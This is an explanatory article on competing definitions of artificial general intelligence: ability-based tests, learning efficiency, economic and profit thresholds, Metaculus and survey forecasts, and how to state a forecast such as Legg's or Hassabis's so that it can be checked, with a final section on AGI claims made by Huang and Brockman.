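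Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, using an earlier set of scores that averaged 58%. A single score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the calculation replaces any zero with a millionth of full marks. If the replacement were 1%, the geometric mean would be about 39%. No practical memory test could distinguish a millionth from 1%, so the 16% mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of replacement value.

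Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Fourati supports it by noting that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to the ordinary average of 58%. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's percentage depends on how hard its designers made it. An easier set of puzzles could have produced scores close to 58%.

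The strict rules also treat every ability as essential. That is plausible for long-term memory but much less so for some of the narrower abilities. GPT-5 got 6 of the 10 points for auditory processing, all for speech recognition and voice quality, and none for distinguishing the sounds within words, keeping rhythm or judging music. When Fourati combines these narrower scores by geometric mean, the result for hearing falls from 60% to almost zero. By the same rule, a well-educated adult who is completely tone-deaf would have almost no auditory ability. Anyone who multiplies scores therefore has to decide first which abilities a general intelligence needs.

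A system reaches AGI at the same point under all these rules. No ability can score more than 100%, so every rule gives 100% only when all ten abilities reach it. The choice of rule matters to people who use the total to measure how far is left to go. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a total 30 points higher than GPT-4, released in March 2023. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029. Multiplying the ability scores instead gives both models zero, so there is no trend to extend. A forecaster would do better to ask when researchers will solve the memory problem than to extend either series.

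### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers also set out an ability-based measure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026). They think earlier efforts, including those of Hendrycks and Chollet, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

Burnell and colleagues' list of ten "faculties" differs from the one Hendrycks and colleagues use. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it.

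Testers would first give the AI many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret and varied in format, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Testers would then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, they would work out what percentage of the people the AI outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. These are not combined into a total score, so nobody has to decide how much weight each faculty deserves.

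Burnell and colleagues partly settle which people an AI must match. They propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree. They reason that real-world work draws on knowledge people develop through schooling. This group is a little more selective than "people" in Legg's definition, and much less selective than the skilled practitioners in Levels of AGI.

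An AI that scored above the median on all ten faculties would be close to a minimal AGI, but it could still fail Legg's test because each faculty score combines many tasks. For example, it could do well on memory overall but be very bad at remembering faces, and Legg would disqualify it for that one failure. Burnell and colleagues do not present their profile as a pass mark for AGI or claim that it can replace trials of an AI in the job it will do.

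The framework has not yet been used to judge any real system. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google DeepMind launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, to develop the missing tests.

### Whether a machine's notes count as memory

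The zero for long-term memory depends on what the testers count as part of the AI. *A bad definition of AGI*, an October 2025 LessWrong post, calls the zero unsurprising because Hendrycks and colleagues disabled external tools for the memory tests. It also calls them inconsistent for letting GPT-5 write out its reasoning before answering, which uses the model's strength in writing to make up for weak logic.

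The post illustrates the objection with the tines, an alien species in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. A single tine is about as clever as a wolf, but a pack of four or five forms one mind as intelligent as a person. An AI built the same way, from parts that are intelligent only together, would fail any test that required switching some of them off.

That is a good argument against ruling out a memory because of where it is stored. But Hendrycks and colleagues also object that the workarounds fail when the work lasts long enough. Testers can check this by giving the AI several weeks of work with every tool switched on, correcting it in the first week, and seeing whether it still applies the corrections in the fourth. If it does so as reliably as a person would, its notes work as memory.

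Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how a product works, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. The disadvantage is that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, although a calculator, for example, improves a person's arithmetic without making them more intelligent. Testing the whole system is still the better choice for Legg's forecast, because he is predicting an agent that can do what people do, and people use aids such as notes.

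### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a program skilled by giving it built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. Suppose two programs play a new board game equally well, one after fifty practice games and the other after fifty million. They would score the same on a test of playing strength. Chollet would rate the first as more intelligent, provided its programmers hadn't written the strategy into it.

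He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, for one task:

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had before it started learning the task. Experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test situations differ from anything the system could have prepared for. Chollet averages the measure over a range of tasks. He expresses the quantities through the length of the shortest computer program that would do a given job. No procedure can calculate that length in general, so testers can use the formula to design tests but can't compute a score directly from it.

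Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, as a practical test. In its original form, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each made up of an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, getting every cell right. For example, in one pair a blue outline might be filled with red, while another outline with a gap stays empty. The solver would have to notice that only closed shapes get filled.

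The design tries to hold priors and experience roughly constant. The puzzles need only ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist, that small collections can be counted and that shapes can be symmetrical. They don't need language or facts about the world, so a model can't rely on what it has read on the internet. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits experience. A private set of puzzles keeps developers from training on the answers.

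For a time, the ARC tests exposed a weakness that other tests missed. Aguilera Briones points out that the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved only 24% of a private set of problems that people find easy. In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics. AI scores have since risen steeply, including on the interactive ARC-AGI-3, so the 24% score is a poor guide to the abilities of systems in late 2026.

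A high score may still not mean efficient learning. Developers can't train on the private puzzles, but they can generate millions of similar ones and train on those. Chollet's formula counts that training as experience, which should lower the rating, but the ordinary score is only the percentage of puzzles solved. Developers can also spend more computing power on each puzzle. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* gives Chollet's figures for o3, an older OpenAI model, as about $30 per task in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. Chollet's original formula leaves out computing cost, so a thorough report would need to give the cost and the training data along with the score.

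Grid puzzles also cover only a small part of cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this kind of abstract reasoning as part of on-the-spot reasoning, one of their ten abilities. An AI might solve every puzzle but remember none of them the next day.

Even a perfect measure of learning efficiency would not identify the same systems as Legg's definition. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says that young children learn quickly and flexibly but aren't great long-term planners. She thinks such abilities can be in tension and there is no such thing as general intelligence. A machine that learned as well as a small child might be very intelligent by Chollet's definition and still unable to do most of what adults do.

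A system that needs a million times more data than a person to become competent could pass Legg's test and still be a poor learner by Chollet's standard. Legg based his forecast on the expectation that models would train on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. If two systems end up with the same skills, Chollet's formula gives the one with more training a lower rating. For Legg, the amount of training doesn't matter as long as the agent can now do what people do. That includes learning new things, so his search team could disqualify a system that had only memorised its skills.

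### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition appeals to governments, employers and workers, who care more about whether a machine can do people's jobs than about its memory profile. Jobs also involve much that tests leave out, such as vague instructions and awkward customers. Employers have a strong reason to check the quality of the work because they are spending their own money on it.

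The definition is hard to apply because "most" could refer to tasks, working hours or wages. Suppose caring for people takes up 60% of all working hours but earns 40% of all wages, and an AI outperforms humans at everything else. The AI would then outperform humans at most work measured by wages, but not by hours. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work, so whether an AI meets the definition may depend on what robots can do.

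The value of work also changes once machines can do it. Firms once paid rooms full of clerks to do arithmetic, which nobody would pay for today. If testers updated the list of valuable work each year, every job that AI made cheap would count for less, and the AI might never outperform people at most of the work that was still valuable. Testers could avoid this by fixing the list in advance, for instance by using the jobs and wages of 2025.

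Small changes in an economic definition can shift the forecast date by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for full automation of labour. Both questions were about what machines could do, not what firms would adopt, so the 69-year gap comes largely from asking about tasks in one and occupations in the other.

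### The $100 billion threshold

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, used to license only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 TechCrunch report that the two companies had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

A profit threshold suits a contract because accountants can check it, but it fails as a definition of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. A company with a true AGI might also make no profit, either because it gave the system away or because rivals had equally good ones.

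The companies later changed the arrangement twice. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone.

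So the $100 billion figure no longer describes what the two companies mean by AGI. The change also removes one conflict of interest, because under the old terms OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft could lose. OpenAI may still benefit from publicity if people believe it has built an AGI, but a declaration should no longer determine what Microsoft receives.

### Why economic effects can come late

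An AI may be able to do a job long before it changes employment or profits, partly because of cost. A system that can solve a problem for $3,000 has little effect if a person will solve it for $30.

Another is that most jobs mix tasks that AI can do with tasks that it can't. If AI instantly does a share f of the work and people do the rest at their usual speed, output per person rises by a factor of at most

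1 / (1 − f)

If a firm automates half of its work, its output can at most double. Automating 90% can raise output tenfold, but only if the firm finds ten times as much work for its staff. A single remaining step, such as a legally required signature from a qualified person, can delay all the rest.

Firms must also reorganise before they get the full benefit of AI. The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay with electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. At first, many factories used an electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The larger gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the floor around the flow of materials. AI may spread faster, since firms can buy it over the internet, but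 they still have to give it access to their records, check its work and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

Legg could therefore be right about minimal AGI before 2028 even if that year's employment figures look ordinary. Large profits would be equally weak evidence that he was right, since narrow AI can also generate them. Economic evidence becomes stronger with time. If employers still couldn't trust a minimal AGI with routine office work at any price five years after a company announced it, slow adoption would no longer be a convincing explanation.

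### Comparing the definitions with Legg's

Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definitions. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance could support the claim. Definitions based on human abilities or learning efficiency did not support it, and the economic definitions couldn't settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, so the result is an illustration rather than an independent finding. Aguilera Briones also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it and who certifies the result. An interest in the result is a reason to want an outside judge, though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

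| Definition | What it measures | Who judges | Could a system pass and still fail Legg's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-educated adult | ten human abilities, all at 100% | anyone who runs the tests | yes, if the search team finds an ordinary task that the tests missed, though this would be hard |
| DeepMind profile, if above the median on all ten faculties counted as a pass | rank among adults with secondary education | the testers, with an independent audit | yes, because a good score for a faculty can include failed tasks |
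| Chollet's definition | efficiency in learning new skills | nobody for the full definition; the organisers of ARC-AGI for its puzzles | yes, because a fast learner may lack memory or ordinary knowledge |
| OpenAI's charter | performance at most economically valuable work | the charter names no judge | yes, because it may fail at ordinary tasks outside that work |
| $100 billion in profit | money earned | formerly a matter for OpenAI and Microsoft | yes, easily, because a narrow product could earn it |

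## Stating a forecast so that it can be checked

Nathan Benaich, of the investment firm Air Street Capital, publishes a yearly review of AI with predictions for the next twelve months, then grades them publicly a year later. The State of AI Report (2026) makes nine predictions, the last of which reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other eight describe observable events, such as a US state passing a law that requires businesses to accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), objects that nobody can grade the AGI prediction, because Benaich doesn't define the term. At the end of 2027, one reader could say that AGI had arrived and another that it was still far off, and neither could prove the other wrong.

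Lee contrasts "AGI 2027" with Benaich's 2025 prediction about AI agents that shop for people, which had thresholds, including more than 5% of large retailers' online sales. Agents did buy things, but sales fell short of the threshold, so Benaich marked the prediction as a miss. Readers learned that agents had started shopping for people but only on a small scale, and they will learn nothing comparable from "AGI 2027".

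Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of minimal AGI, and the choice of definition largely determines the forecast date. Lee also gives this as the case for leaving the definition out, but it is a better reason to give separate dates for two or three definitions than to give a single date with no definition.

### Six things to write down

To make a loose statement checkable, a forecaster needs to settle the following:

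1. The event. A company might finish an AI in March, announce it in June, and put it on sale in September. An outside panel might accept it as AGI a year later. The forecast has to name one of these.
2. The definition. This covers the comparison group, the tasks and the required reliability. It should also fix a year for the human standard, because people with AI tools may get better at their jobs.
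3. The deadline, as a calendar date.
4. The probability of the event by that date. A range such as "five to ten years" needs a probability for each end.
5. Any condition, such as the absence of a global catastrophe.
6. The judge, who might be a named person or a panel, and the evidence the judge will accept.

"AGI 2027" gives only a deadline, and an unclear one. Benaich's predictions cover the twelve months from October 2026, so the deadline could be in October or December 2027.

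Legg's forecast of November 2026 is much easier to check. We could state it as a 65% chance that, before 1 January 2028, someone will have built an AI agent that passes the test Legg described in December 2025. That test includes a search for failures, whose length we could set at two months.

This version still needs a judge and an allowance for the time the test takes. A developer who finished an agent in December 2027 couldn't complete a two-month search before the deadline, so the agent should count from the day it was finished, and the verdict could come as late as, say, the middle of 2028. Legg hasn't agreed to any of these additions. Anyone who rewrites a forecast should mark what they have added and, if possible, ask the forecaster to accept it. Otherwise they may end up grading their own forecast. If the forecaster doesn't answer, the fair course is to grade the statement under each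 plausible reading.

### Whether Hassabis changed his definition or his expectation

Demis Hassabis shortened his forecast several times in 2026, and the successive versions are easier to compare as calendar dates. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) notes that he also gave up the day-to-day management of Google DeepMind in August and is now its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

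| When he spoke | What he said | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | five to ten years | December 2030 to December 2035 |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | January 2031 to January 2036 |
| May 2026 | about 2030 | 2029 to 2031, if "about" means within a year |
| October 2026 | two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

The interpretation of "about" is based on a Stanford talk, quoted by Marcus, in which Hassabis said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year".

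Ten months passed between the December and October statements, so an unchanged forecast of five to ten years would have become roughly four to nine years. Instead, the near end of his range moved 26 months earlier and the far end more than six years earlier, so he had become much less willing to allow for a long delay.

An easier definition could produce the same shift. At Davos in January, Hassabis's definition of AGI required physical intelligence as well as every human cognitive ability, whereas reports of the October interview mention only cognition. But he had already given a range of five to ten years for cognition alone. Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*, a Turkish report on an earlier interview, quotes him defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. Adding physical intelligence in January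 didn't lengthen his range, so dropping it in October probably didn't shorten the range by years.

The cognitive requirement doesn't seem to have changed much either. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes it as the full range of human cognitive abilities, which suggests that the looser phrase "a broad range" in coverage of the interview was only a paraphrase. Hassabis said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," so he most likely now expects much the same capability to arrive sooner.

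Hassabis's forecast had moved in the other direction before. According to 80,000 Hours, in early 2025 he expected AGI in three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030, which is close to his latest range. Yet in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he sees a "very good chance" of AGI within five years and presents this as unchanged since 2010, when Legg predicted that it would take twenty years. According to Tom's Guide, he has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

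None of the statements in the table includes a probability. In the interview that Yeniçağ covered, Hassabis gave about a 50% chance of AGI "in the next five to ten years", which could mean 50% by the fifth year or 50% by the tenth. "Two to three years" could likewise be his best guess or a range he is almost sure of. The best guess is more plausible, because in January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably need one or two more big innovations, and nobody can predict the timing of an innovation to within a year.

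Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test" comes closer to a checkable event. In the Free Press Journal's version, developers train an AI on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In Exame's version, the knowledge stops at 1901 and the AI has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. A judge would have to choose one version, make sure no later physics had leaked into the training data, and decide how many attempts and hints to allow. The test would still cover only one of the abilities in Hassabis's definition.

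Hassabis could therefore restate his October statement as a p% chance, where p is his own estimate, that a single AI system will match people across the full range of cognitive abilities, excluding robotics, before 1 November 2029, in the opinion of a named panel. Tom's Guide's headline said that human-level AI could arrive "by 2028", which is only the near end of the range.

### Two Metaculus questions three years apart

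Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. It combines their answers into a community forecast with a median date. Anthony (2020) set the easier of its two main AGI questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. The harder one is about the "first general AI system". The table's criteria for the easier question come from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, which has the original wording. Most of the criteria for the harder question come from a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

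| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People who can do the tasks | a typical college-educated person, easily | at least some people |
| Conversation | reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | at least 90% on a robust Winograd test (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) | at least 90% average accuracy on a set of questions from many subjects |
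| Technical skill | 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | at least 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Action | learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
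| Median on 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |

In a Turing test, human judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial one, the judges try to expose the machine. A single unified system has to meet all four criteria in either question.

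The change of criteria moves the median by more than three years and more than halves the probability of arrival before 2028. Forecasters give weakly general AI slightly more than a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, or about 54% if they spread the next 25% of their probability evenly between the median and November 2029. They give the first general AI system less than a 25% chance, because its lower quartile falls in March 2028.

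Neither figure is an independent estimate of minimal AGI. A system could meet the easier criteria but be unable to learn a job over several weeks, so Legg's search team would reject it. The harder criteria include tasks that only some people can do, and also robotics, which Legg leaves out, so an AI might be a minimal AGI for years before it could assemble the car.

### Disputes over the criteria

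As of 26 October 2026, forecasters in effect gave about a 25% chance that a system publicly described by 23 September would turn out to qualify as weakly general AI. The forecast can include past dates because the answer is the day someone first described the qualifying system in public, even if the judges approve it much later. Some of that 25% may come from people who hadn't updated their forecasts.

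Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued in February 2026 that leading models had met every criterion except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News (2026). A month later, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) relayed a more detailed version, which credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT. These are second-hand accounts, and three different models can't meet a criterion that requires one unified system. The reported SAT result was about 75% accuracy, but the question requires a score at the 75th percentile of students. The question also limits the SAT exams allowed in the training data, which is hard to check because outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on.

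The Turing test is the most contentious of the four criteria. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest because the judges are trying to make the machine fail. A judge may also expose a very capable machine without finding any weakness in its thinking, for example by asking for something its developer trained it to refuse. A company that never trains its AI to pass as human could therefore delay the date the criteria are met, for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do.

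Metaculus accepts either a direct demonstration or a credible, confident statement from the developers. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The question will therefore probably get an answer, but the answer may not be about AGI as most people understand it. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a prediction market, puts a 76% chance on a system meeting even the harder criteria without being an AGI. Few people have traded and the market's creator will decide by personal judgement, so the percentage is weak evidence. Still, a precise list of tests makes disputes about the verdict less likely but measures only what is on the list, so a system could pass without being an AGI.

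The medians of the two questions can also move in opposite directions. The entries are Metaculus's medians on each date. The March figures come from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

| Date | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

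Between October 2025 and March 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI shifted to six months later, while the median for the first general AI system shifted to ten months earlier. A journalist could truthfully have reported either change as a shift in when forecasters expect AGI. Between June and October 2026, both dates became earlier, and the one for the first general AI system did so by more than two years.

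### How surveys word the question

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveys a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI that meets two conditions:

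- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, measured against performance in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This standard is far above what a typical person can do. It also rules out an AI that is good enough but too expensive. If a lawyer's work costs $100 an hour, an AI that did the same work for $600 wouldn't count.

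The Institute didn't ask directly when such an AI would exist. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and then for the year if this happened. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050. News reports tend to keep the year and drop the 80%. Putting the two together gives a chance of about 40% by 2050:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

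The experts also gave a conditional chance of 25% by 2039, which becomes 20% overall. The conditional chance has to reach 62.5% for the overall chance to be 50%. The experts gave a conditional chance of 75% by 2065, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the overall median at about 2057. This conversion is rough because the Institute reports the median answer to each question separately, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

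The wording is also slightly inconsistent. A footnote describes the event as the first year in which a commercial AI outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so AI could meet the two descriptions on different dates.

The dates of 2047 and 2116 that Aguilera Briones cites come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The 2047 date is for high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2116 date is for full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to every occupation.

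| Forecast | Who answered, and when | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus forecasters, October 2026 | none | September 2027 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus forecasters, October 2026 | none | November 2030 |
| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | AI experts, April and May 2026 | most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | 2050 |
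| The same | superforecasters, April and May 2026 | the same | 2047 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, October 2023 | science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, October 2023 | the same | 2116 |

The order of the last two dates makes little sense. An occupation is made up of tasks, so full automation should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the change in wording made the forecast date more than two generations later, perhaps because the researchers thought of neat exercises when they read "task" and of a whole working life, with its exceptions and difficult colleagues, when they read "occupation".

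AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the task figure far more widely than the occupation figure, so readers have mostly seen the earlier date. It combines the two into one estimate because separate figures are easy to quote selectively. The combined figure is a fairer summary of what researchers believe, but it doesn't correspond to any single event that could later prove it right or wrong.

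The superforecasters and the AI researchers both gave 2047, but the two forecasts don't support each other because they are about different things. The researchers were forecasting high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical tasks and has to be cheaper than people, while the superforecasters were forecasting the Institute's AGI, which is limited to non-physical work and still counts if it costs five times as much as people. The researchers also answered two and a half years earlier.

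A forecast about one kind of work can have a much earlier date. Lee cites the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will be able to replace human programmers at AI companies. In April 2026 its two lead forecasters gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030. Someone could consistently expect automated programmers in 2028 and the Institute's AGI in 2050.

### How much Legg's 65% adds to his 50%

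Legg's two latest figures need a common deadline to be comparable, because the 50% that CNA reported on 16 September 2026 was for "by 2028" and the 65% of 25 November was for "before 2028". The second figure is fifteen percentage points higher, although ten weeks had passed without minimal AGI. If Legg had learned nothing else in that time, he should have lowered his figure a little, because less time remained before the deadline.

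A hazard rate shows by how much. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance that nothing happens during a time t is e^(−ht). A 50% chance by a deadline T days away means that e^(−hT) is one half, so h = ln 2 / T. The chance of arrival in the next t days is then

P = 1 − 2^(−t/T)

Here T runs from 16 September 2026 to Legg's original deadline, and t is the 402 days from 25 November 2026 to 1 January 2028. If "by 2028" meant before the year began, T is 472 days:

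P = 1 − 2^(−402/472) ≈ 45%

If it meant before the end of 2028, T is 838 days:

P = 1 − 2^(−402/838) ≈ 28%

So if Legg had meant the start of 2028, the real increase is from 45% to 65%, and his estimate of the hazard rate, the chance that minimal AGI arrives in any given week if it hasn't already, rose to about 1.8 times what it was. If he had meant the end of 2028, the increase is from 28% to 65%, and the hazard rate rose to about 3.2 times what it was.

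The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the hazard rate is constant. AI improves over time, and an AI that can't learn on the job has to acquire that ability before it can be a minimal AGI. The hazard rate should therefore start low and rise. The table shows the baselines recalculated with a hazard rate that starts at zero on 16 September and rises linearly.

| Meaning of "by 2028" | Baseline, constant hazard | Baseline, rising hazard | Legg's new figure |
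|---|---|---|---|
| before the start of 2028 | 45% | 49% | 65% |
| before the end of 2028 | 28% | 19% | 65% |

If the hazard rises over time, the baselines differ more. If the deadline was the start of 2028, little of the probability fell before 25 November, so the baseline barely drops from 50%. If the deadline was the end of 2028, most of the probability falls in 2028 itself, so the chance of arrival before then is small.

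The calculation also treats Legg's September figure as exactly 50%. People round their probabilities, and by "comfortable" with 50% he might have meant anything from 45% to 60%. If he privately thought 60% and meant the start of 2028, the constant-hazard baseline on 25 November would be about 54%, and the true increase would be only eleven points. He might also have changed his mind before September and kept repeating the old number.

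Anyone who keeps giving 50% for the same deadline is becoming more optimistic. As time passes without arrival, the chance of arrival before a fixed date falls unless other evidence raises it, however the hazard rate changes over time. Legg gave 50% by 2028 in October 2023 and again in September 2026, when much less time was left. His unchanged forecast therefore already reflected considerable encouragement from the progress in between.

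The size of the jump may help to show which deadline he had in mind. At a constant hazard, 65% before the start of 2028 implies about 87% before its end. If his September figure was for the end of 2028, his estimate for that date rose from 50% to about 87% in ten weeks, a dramatic change for someone who had kept the same number for years. If it was for the start of 2028, his estimate rose from 50% to 65%. The smaller change fits better with how he presented it, as an adjustment to a long-held estimate, though his 2023 joke about being told in 2029 that he was wrong suggests he meant the end of 2028.

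## Judging a claim that AGI has already arrived

Like a forecast, a claim that AGI already exists needs a definition of AGI and someone to judge whether it has been met. The claim also has to name the system. It is easier to check than a forecast because people can test the system now. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, both made such claims in 2026. Four academics made a more careful claim in the journal *Nature*.

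### Huang's claims in March and September

In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang how long it would be before an AI could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth billions of dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He defended the answer by saying, "You said billion, and you didn't say forever," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He had in mind an AI agent that creates a viral app that is briefly worth a billion dollars and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%, according to R&D World.

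Fridman supplied this standard, though Fortune (2026) later credited it to Huang. It has the same fault as OpenAI's old profit threshold, because a single popular product can make a company valuable, and popularity depends partly on luck. Huang also said only that it was possible for an AI to meet the standard, and gave no example of one that had. Six months later, when a much stronger model was available, Fortune quoted the analyst Luria, who still called a billion-dollar company built by AI "a hypothetical".

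On 6 September Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", crediting GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released three days earlier. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he gave no definition, and he didn't mention the billion-dollar company either. Although he named a real system this time, readers can't test his claim without knowing what he meant by AGI.

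### Brockman's change of mind

In the spring of 2026 Brockman said that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. He could have meant that developers were 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, or that he was 70 to 80% convinced they had reached it. His forecast was clearer. He expected that within a couple of years there would be an AGI that was still jagged but had a high "floor," meaning it could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He conceded that AI at the time still struggled with some very basic tasks.

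In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. At the press briefing on 3 September, he was asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI and said that in his personal view it had, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* ("OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 and claims"). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

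OpenAI did not adopt Brockman's opinion in its launch materials, which made no formal claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", Formosa Deportiva reports in *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes the exchange as proof that AGI has become a marketing term.

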